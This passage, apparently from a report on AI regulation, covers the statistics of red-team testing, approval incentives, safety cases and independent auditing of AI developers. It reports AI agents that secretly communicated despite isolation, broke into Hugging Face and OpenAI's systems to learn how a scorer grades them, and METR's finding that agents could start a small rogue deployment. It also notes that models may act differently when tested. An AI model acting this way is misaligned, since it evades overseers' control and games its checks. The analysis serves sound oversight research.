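*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that if a false approval would do L times as much damage as a false refusal, the regulator should approve a model when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to L. At those odds, approval does no more expected damage than refusal. If a false approval would do 100 times as much damage, the probability that the model is dangerous must be no higher than 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. If it would do only four times as much, the regulator could accept a probability of up to 20 per cent.

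This rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. If L is 100 and the regulator starts out thinking a new model is as likely to be dangerous as not, she should refuse a developer that submits no evidence. To approve the model, she needs a result at least 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If she starts with a 10 per cent probability of danger, a result about 11 times as likely is enough. For a minor update to an approved model, she might start below 1 per cent and need no new evidence.

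Both inputs are open to dispute. A developer has reason to argue for a low L, because most of the harm from a false approval would fall on other people.

### How little a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The auditor can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. For n trials with no failures, the upper limit at the same confidence level is approximately 3/n.

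At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies failure probability by number of uses to compare models whose test scores look similar. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale between testing and deployment as a reason why tests miss failures even when the test questions resemble real use.

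The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. "95 per cent confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that this particular model is below the limit, since that depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. Kaur calculates the chance of a clean run for other failure rates and test sizes.

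| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight public tests that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 questions. Tests of that size are good at ruling out common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. After 520 trials without a failure, the odds that the failure rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall by a factor of almost 14. The odds that it is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 fall by less than 3 per cent.

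Requiring a perfect score also leads to false refusals. Suppose the regulator considers a failure rate of 1 per cent dangerous and 0.1 per cent acceptable. If she requires no failures in 300 trials, she will refuse the acceptable model about 26 per cent of the time. If she instead runs 473 trials and allows one failure, she will refuse it 8 per cent of the time, and the dangerous model will still have a 5 per cent chance of passing. More testing can therefore reduce false refusals without increasing the chance of approving a dangerous model.

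### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats each trial as independent, but test writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of 25 related questions and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 questions provide only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent.

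A clean result puts an upper bound on the model's failure rate after release only if the trials also resemble real use. Kaur compared two public tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that questions within a test were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The tests imitate attackers, while the real queries came from ordinary users, so this difference isn't necessarily a fault. The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every failure and that the model behaves as it would in real use. The second assumption is doubtful if the model recognises the test.

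Attackers deliberately break these assumptions. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to help with a cyberattack. A test of 300 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. An attacker can keep changing his prompts, perhaps failing many times, until he finds one that works. He can then use it every day and share it with others, and the model's failure rate on his later requests could be close to 100 per cent.

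A regulator can instead ask experts to attack the model as a determined user would. In Kaur's invented example, an expert campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the failure rate in question is 1 in 1,000. With even starting odds and L at 100, three independent failed campaigns would justify approval. But if the campaign would instead succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

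An expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the last. To estimate how often the method catches dangerous models, the auditor also has to try it on a model she already knows to be dangerous. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

The next failure may also be of a kind nobody has seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt a statistical method for estimating the chance that the next animal observed will belong to a species not seen before. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred only once in 1,000 test sessions, a classic estimate of the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 12 in 1,000.

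A developer that recalculates this figure after every session and stops when it looks good can easily stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that holds at all stages of testing at once, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than a simpler one that doesn't protect against stopping early. But their method treats a trivial new fault and a catastrophic one alike unless the tester defines failure narrowly, and it suits ordinary use better than deliberate attack. Its guarantee also depends on knowing how the test sessions relate to future use.

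### Making a bad application unprofitable

A developer chooses whether to apply for approval, and a lenient test may attract worse models. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this choice for an applicant that knows its product is bad. If applying costs C, approval is worth R, and the product passes by luck with probability a, the applicant expects to lose money only if aR is less than C.

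Suppose a review costs the applicant $10 million and wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad products. If approval is worth $100 million, an applicant with a bad product expects to gain $5 million and pay $10 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $50 million, so it applies. Bates and colleagues show that if bad products outnumber good ones by 20 to 1 and the test passes 80 per cent of good ones, 56 per cent of approved products will be bad. To deter bad applicants when approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator must bring the false-approval rate below 1 per cent.

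A fixed pass mark is therefore likely to be too lax for the most lucrative models and stricter than deterrence requires for less lucrative ones. Tightening it also takes a lot of testing. An auditor needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving a model that fails once in 1,000 uses. The regulator could instead require a deposit that the developer forfeits on refusal. By the same arithmetic, a deposit of just over $42 million would deter the bad applicant in the $1 billion example even with a 5 per cent false-approval rate, but a small developer with a safe model might be unable to afford it. Money already spent on training doesn't deter a bad applicant, because the developer can't recover it by not applying.

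Bates and colleagues also consider rewards that grow with the strength of the evidence. A regulator can deter applicants with bad products by capping the profit allowed for each possible test result, so that the average cap for a bad product is no more than the cost of applying. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to applicants that choose when to stop testing. The method uses a running evidence score that starts at 1. For a bad product, the score averages at most 1 whenever the applicant stops, so it has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

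If a review costs the applicant $10 million, the regulator could permit a limited release worth $50 million when the score reaches 10 and a wider release worth another $500 million when it reaches 100. A bad applicant can then expect to gain at most $5 million from each stage, or $10 million in total, which only covers the cost of the review. Bluffing therefore brings no expected profit, though even a limited release of a dangerous model could do great harm.

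Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would also discourage bad applicants, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. The more serious limitation for AI is that a developer often doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. If it thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, it expects to pass the 5 per cent test 42.5 per cent of the time, and with approval worth $1 billion, applying is clearly worthwhile. The threat of losing money can't screen out a developer that is honestly mistaken about its model, so the test has to do that.

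### Who decides when testing stops

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a developer that pays for testing and wants approval whether or not its product is safe. The developer and the regulator both see the results as they arrive and update the same estimate of the probability that the product is safe. The developer gives up when the estimate falls too low to justify paying for more tests. How high the estimate must be for approval depends on who decides when testing ends.

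Suppose the regulator values approval of a safe model at +1 and approval of a dangerous one at −4. She breaks even when the model is 80 per cent likely to be safe. If the developer can make only one, final request for approval, it will stop testing as soon as the estimate reaches 80 per cent, because further results could only hurt its chances. The regulator can't ask for more tests, so she approves the model.

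If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, she will hold out for a higher probability that the model is safe, since she doesn't pay for the tests. The developer foresees this and abandons doubtful models sooner. If she can commit to a standard in advance, her best choice lies between these two levels, because the developer will keep testing longer if the standard is more lenient. The table applies this to 1,000 safe and 1,000 dangerous models, using invented levels for when the developer gives up and for the two higher standards.

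| | Developer makes one final request | Regulator commits to a standard | Regulator can keep asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer gives up when probability of safety falls to | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Regulator approves at | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Dangerous models approved | 240 | 93 | 25 |
| Safe models not approved | 40 | 160 | 525 |
| Net value to the regulator | 0 | 467 | 375 |

When the developer decides when testing ends, the regulator does no better on average than by refusing every model. Both sides do better with commitment than with open-ended demands, and the developer gets 933 approvals instead of 500. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this holds generally in their theory.

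They count the developer's gains and costs equally with everyone else's, so they also find that letting the developer decide when to stop testing can be best for society if testing or delay is costly enough. If each approval in the table were worth 3 to the developer, the total before testing costs would be 3,600 with a final request and 3,267 with a committed standard. When testing and delay cost nothing, the ranking reverses, and a regulator who can commit avoids both errors. For models that could cause mass casualties, the cost of testing is small compared with the possible harm, so the argument for letting the developer decide when to stop seems weak.

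The theory assumes that approval is irreversible and that developers can't hide results. But a developer might run its tests privately and submit only the best results, unless the regulator requires a full list of tests. And if researchers discover a new kind of attack during a review, a regulator who keeps to the standard she promised may approve a model she now believes is dangerous.

### Safety cases

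Some evidence about a model can't be judged against a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AISI made safety cases for AI a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

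Larch, the invented model from earlier, shows how a developer might argue for approval. The developer can't argue that Larch is too weak to be dangerous, because with its refusals removed it completed 55 per cent of the working hacking tasks, above the limit of 50. The developer could instead argue that customers won't be able to use this ability. To do so, it would have to support separate claims that the safeguards resist attack, that staff would notice misuse quickly, and that thieves could not steal the weights. A regulator can then challenge each claim and the reasoning that connects it to the conclusion. If the evidence covers attacks by customers but not theft, she can see the gap, which she couldn't see from a single score.

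Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Many AI safety cases concentrate on tests of a finished model, while engineers in other industries begin the argument during design and revise it until the system goes out of service. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of decisions made throughout its development, as well as its test results. For an AI model, such decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

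The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that building a case for safety harms developers' reasoning, and thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Some of the AI literature suggests, as a remedy, that the regulator also review an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, a regulator who hears only from a company that wants approval has good reason to pay someone to argue against approval.

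Safety cases also make it harder to apply the results of Bates and of Henry and Ottaviani. Nobody can calculate how often a persuasive argument for a dangerous model would succeed, so the regulator can't check whether bad applications are unprofitable. She also can't easily commit to a standard such as "convincing", and the developer may fear endless requests for more evidence. She could reduce both problems by fixing pass marks for claims that tests can settle, such as how often the safeguards stop an expert attack, and using judgement for the rest.

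### Choosing the decision before the data

A regulator may already hold data that developers had to report for other reasons. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use driverless cars to show why such data can be a poor basis for approving or refusing a system. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report disengagements, which occur when the automated system gives up control or a human takes over. People then used the reports to compare companies, although the requirement did not cover all of their testing. The companies also drove on different roads, and a company could improve its apparent record by choosing easier ones.

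Federal crash reports count crashes but not miles driven, so a company with more cars will tend to look worse. Several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies learn about crashes more easily than others. Lin and colleagues regard a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars as stronger evidence, because it compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. The study's conclusions still apply only to roads and conditions like those it covered.

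The same mistakes are possible with reports of AI incidents. Suppose one developer reports 40 cases of serious misuse and another reports 10. If the first has ten times as many users, it has fewer reported cases per user. If it also monitors its users more closely, the second developer's true number could be far higher than 10. A regulator who ranked the two by their reported totals would penalise the first developer for monitoring more closely.

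Lin and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the decision and working back to the data. A regulator deciding whether an AI agent may have unrestricted internet access needs to know how often it breaks its limits per task, on what kinds of task, and how reliably the developer detects these breaches. She has to ask for those records before the trial begins, because a developer that didn't log the number of tasks may be unable to reconstruct it later. Incomplete incident reports are still useful to a regulator who only wants early warning of new dangers.

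Their paper is a conceptual argument from one industry, and they did not test their recommendations on AI models. They also do not resolve the problem that the developer, which has the most to gain from a favourable reading of the records, usually has the most complete ones. Waymo's own staff, for example, took part in the mileage study, and outsiders could not have done it from public crash reports alone.

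## What private auditors are shown, who picks them and who pays

Outside assessors of AI developers have to get most of their evidence from the developers. A contract usually sets what the assessors will see and may publish. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Two assessments in 2026 went further, and their terms are public.

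### One report on four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

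METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR first wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier contracts.

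The companies had the right to redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some redactions it didn't note removed interesting supporting details. A company could also withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, so they can't count a firm's silence against it, as they would in the theories of Grossman and Milgrom.

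METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies. This affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader commenting on the summary saw a structural problem in that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

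Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks comparing results across companies helps press them to behave better, but gives them more to lose by sharing private information. An assessor who mainly wants to know the overall level of risk may therefore learn more by not ranking companies. A regulator deciding on one company's model, however, would need to know which company each finding was about.

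### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had narrower terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

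| | Within the terms | Outside the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards | Related activity during training since May; the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed | Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern; how it arose in training; whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate |
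| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents | The internal model behind the other 95 per cent |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | The general scope and terms of the investigation | Any other non-public information that OpenAI chose to redact |

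OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the incident.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. After they noted in their drafts that the data had weaknesses, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen with a simpler search meant to find every agent that had used the message board. An assessor with no legal powers can therefore sometimes get more evidence by stating in writing what it can't conclude, at least when the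 company wants a credible report.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did most of that analysis. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What the critics and the investigators said

According to Fortune (2026), commentators asked why the investigators had only six days on site, and why OpenAI had limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face when its agents had earlier broken into OpenAI's own network. Some critics said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the same people next time.

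The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. The exceptions include some information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

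Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. This influenced their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

Both sides can be right. The statement on redactions is good evidence that OpenAI did not secretly remove an important finding, but it covers only what the investigators knew. A regulator would have to answer several of the questions outside their terms of reference, such as whether the safeguards were adequate, before letting a similar model back into use.

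### From vetoes to redactions

METR's contracts over the past year show that developers have given up some control over what assessors publish, though not steadily.

| METR's work | What METR examined | The company's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of safety tests for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, October 2025 | OpenAI's methods and results | OpenAI had to approve publication | METR published its review and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations |
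| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | Each company could redact | METR published without needing approval |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model, through an interface, for 10 business days | Anthropic could edit the summary | METR agreed to the final text |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto | Anthropic redacted nothing |
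| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | A wide range of private evidence | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The terms of the first come from METR (2025) and those of the Opus 5.5 test from METR (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. They had started work before Anthropic announced new terms for its evaluators.

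In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR employees have moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

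METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer can remove from an assessment when it has the right to redact. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

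Deeper access can make an assessor's public report harder to check, because more of the assessor's reasoning then depends on trade secrets about how the company trains its models. When METR had seen only a risk report, Anthropic found nothing to remove from METR's public report.

Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, for an assessor turning private evidence into a public conclusion, which requires the public to trust the assessor. Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, is more worried about it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and researchers haven't settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant's opinion is useful without the underlying invoices because accountants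 share rules for reaching it. AI assessors have no such rules yet, and other experts need to see the evidence to develop them. Giving the full report only to a regulator would not meet this need unless the regulator could share the evidence with researchers.

### Dependence without fees

METR does not charge developers for these assessments. It is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. A company that dislikes a report therefore can't cut off METR's main income, but it can refuse to cooperate next time. Buck says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. Losing them would do more harm to an organisation whose main work is assessing companies from the inside.

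In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

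Gyges was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fails on authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic let METR in by choice and can presumably end the arrangement. The other two problems are easier to fix, with more money and stricter rules on conflicts of interest. But few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another.

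### What changed when firms stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. For that half, the researchers made four changes over two years:

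1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent an independent team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements put the figure at about 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, so auditors were probably inventing them rather than measuring badly.

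Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, so it is unlikely that the new one just attracted more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

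The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only one, such as central payment.

### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

Like Gujarat's auditors, AI auditors would probably report more honestly if the firms they audit couldn't reward them for leniency and somebody checked their work. There is no obvious reason they would be immune to the pressures that led most of Gujarat's auditors to misreport. But AI auditing lacks several of the conditions that made Gujarat's reform work.

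Random assignment does less to keep auditors independent when few are qualified. Suppose three groups are qualified to audit AI developers, and each year a lottery assigns one to each developer. The chance that a developer will get this year's auditor again within the next five years is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. With 40 qualified auditors it would be 12 per cent. An auditor who expects to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if neither chose the other. The lottery would still stop a developer from replacing an auditor with a more lenient one.

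Audits that rely on judgement are also harder to check by repeating them. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, or rerun a hacking test on the same version of an AI model, and compare its result with the first. But a judgement about whether a company would notice a rogue deployment has no correct answer to compare it with, and a second team would have to repeat weeks of interviews and reading. The same problem makes it hard to pay auditors for accuracy. If they earned bonuses only for the parts that someone could verify, they might neglect the rest.

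In Gujarat, the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish serious polluters, which gave factories a reason to respond to honest audits. A developer that voluntarily invites an assessor in faces no such threat. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR already takes no fees, so a central pool of money would do little for it. A rule that developers must admit whichever auditor they are assigned would do much more, because a company could no longer punish a critical report by withholding access.

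### An audit law that employers could ignore

New York City's Local Law 144 makes bias audits compulsory, but enforcement is weak. Since July 2023, employers that screen job applicants or staff with certain automated tools have had to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 20 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the most successful group, the first group's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can't fail the audit.

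For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt, ignoring the law or hiding a bad result.

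The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for the law was not enforcing it effectively. The agency relied on complaints but had received only two in two years, and the city's hotline misdirected most of the comptroller's test calls about the law. The agency found one case of non-compliance when it looked at 32 companies itself, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

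Missing audits should be easier to detect in frontier AI, because a regulator has only a handful of developers to watch and can check whether each has published an audit. But the problem of scope could recur. If a law applies only to models that a developer classifies as dangerous, or to uses that only the developer can see, the developer in effect decides whether it needs an audit. A complaints system would also do little, because the public can't see how a company tests a model or uses it internally.

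### A profession of AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out eight principles for an auditing profession meant to avoid such failures.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI |
| Whole organisation | Auditors examine hardware, management and internal use, as well as individual models |
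| Levels of assurance | Each audit states how much confidence it can support |
| Access | Auditors get secure access to private information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff |
| Continuous monitoring | Findings lapse when the facts behind them change |
| Independence | Auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving to or from the industry |
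| Rigour | Auditors choose their own measures and can change the scope when problems emerge |
| Clarity | The public gets a standard report, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full version |

The third principle has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

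The investigation at OpenAI shows that this is still a long way off. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had, but they had no direct access to the systems the transcripts came from. They also could not extend their questions when they learned of related incidents, which the principle on rigour would allow them to do.

The proposal has some good defences against capture, where auditors come to serve the companies they audit. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. If the new body repeated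 some of the audits, it would do much the same job as Gujarat's independent measuring team.

Who pays is less settled. The proposal calls for urgent research into ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it does not make central payment a condition of an audit. It relies mainly on insurers and government buyers to spread the practice by asking for audits. A developer could still refuse if it can do without the insurance policy or contract. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the many people who wrote the paper, and those organisations would probably gain from a larger market for audits, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

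### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes giving private assessors more power. Under their scheme, a government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators, and every AI company must buy the services of one. The private regulators set detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw a licence from any whose clients miss the targets. American legislators have taken up a related idea, the licensed independent verification organisation.

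Private regulators could pay for scarce technical experts and update their methods faster than a government agency. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger, and rely on the government to set the outcomes and take licences away.

That works best for frequent, measurable harms. Suppose a careful regulator's clients each have a 1 per cent chance of a severe accident in any year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 3 per cent chance. If each regulator has five clients, the chance of going five years without an accident is 47 per cent (0.97²⁵) for the lax regulator and 78 per cent for the careful one. The government could learn little from a clean record about which regulator it was dealing with, and the first clear evidence might be a disaster. To judge the regulators sooner, the government would have to inspect their work, which would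 require some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply.

The way the government pays private regulators could weaken their oversight. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which companies and regulators adjust their behaviour over time. In the model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies learn to behave whenever regulators are watching closely. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and lose interest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when they miss something they should have found. Someone would then have to check the regulators' work, as the repeat measurements did for auditors in Gujarat.

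### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This is meant to prevent financial ties between assessors and the companies they assess. As an example of such ties, the paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and overlooked signs of fraud.

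Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, that would be between $9.5 million and $50 million. Even $9.5 million would cover the computing bill for the OpenAI investigation more than 20 times, although skilled staff and secure offices would cost extra. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

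The fund would stop an assessor's income from depending on the company it assesses, as the central pool did in Gujarat. Companies could still pressure the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, and they want industry to have a say in how the fund works. If contributions are voluntary, a few large companies could threaten to leave after a run of critical reports. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would need a law.

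| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Can the firm avoid an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central pool | An independent team | No |
| New York City | The employer | The employer | The city, mainly after complaints | Often, by deciding that the law does not apply |
| METR's 2026 assessments | The company and METR | METR's donors, with free model use from companies | No public body | Yes |
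| Brundage and colleagues | The company, under standard terms | Still open | An auditor of auditors | Yes, unless insurers, buyers or legislators insist |
| Regulatory markets | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government | No |
| Common fund | The fund | Companies, through the fund | An accreditation body | Yes, while membership is voluntary |

None of the proposals for AI includes everything Gujarat tried, but the proposals could be combined. A fund could assign and pay the auditors, an auditor of auditors could check their work, and a law could require developers to admit them. The auditor of auditors could start with the parts of an audit that have a right answer, such as by rerunning a sample of tests or confirming that transcripts are complete. For the rest, a second group of experts could read the unredacted evidence and say whether they would have reached the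 same conclusion.

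## Government testing without a licensing law in the United States and Britain

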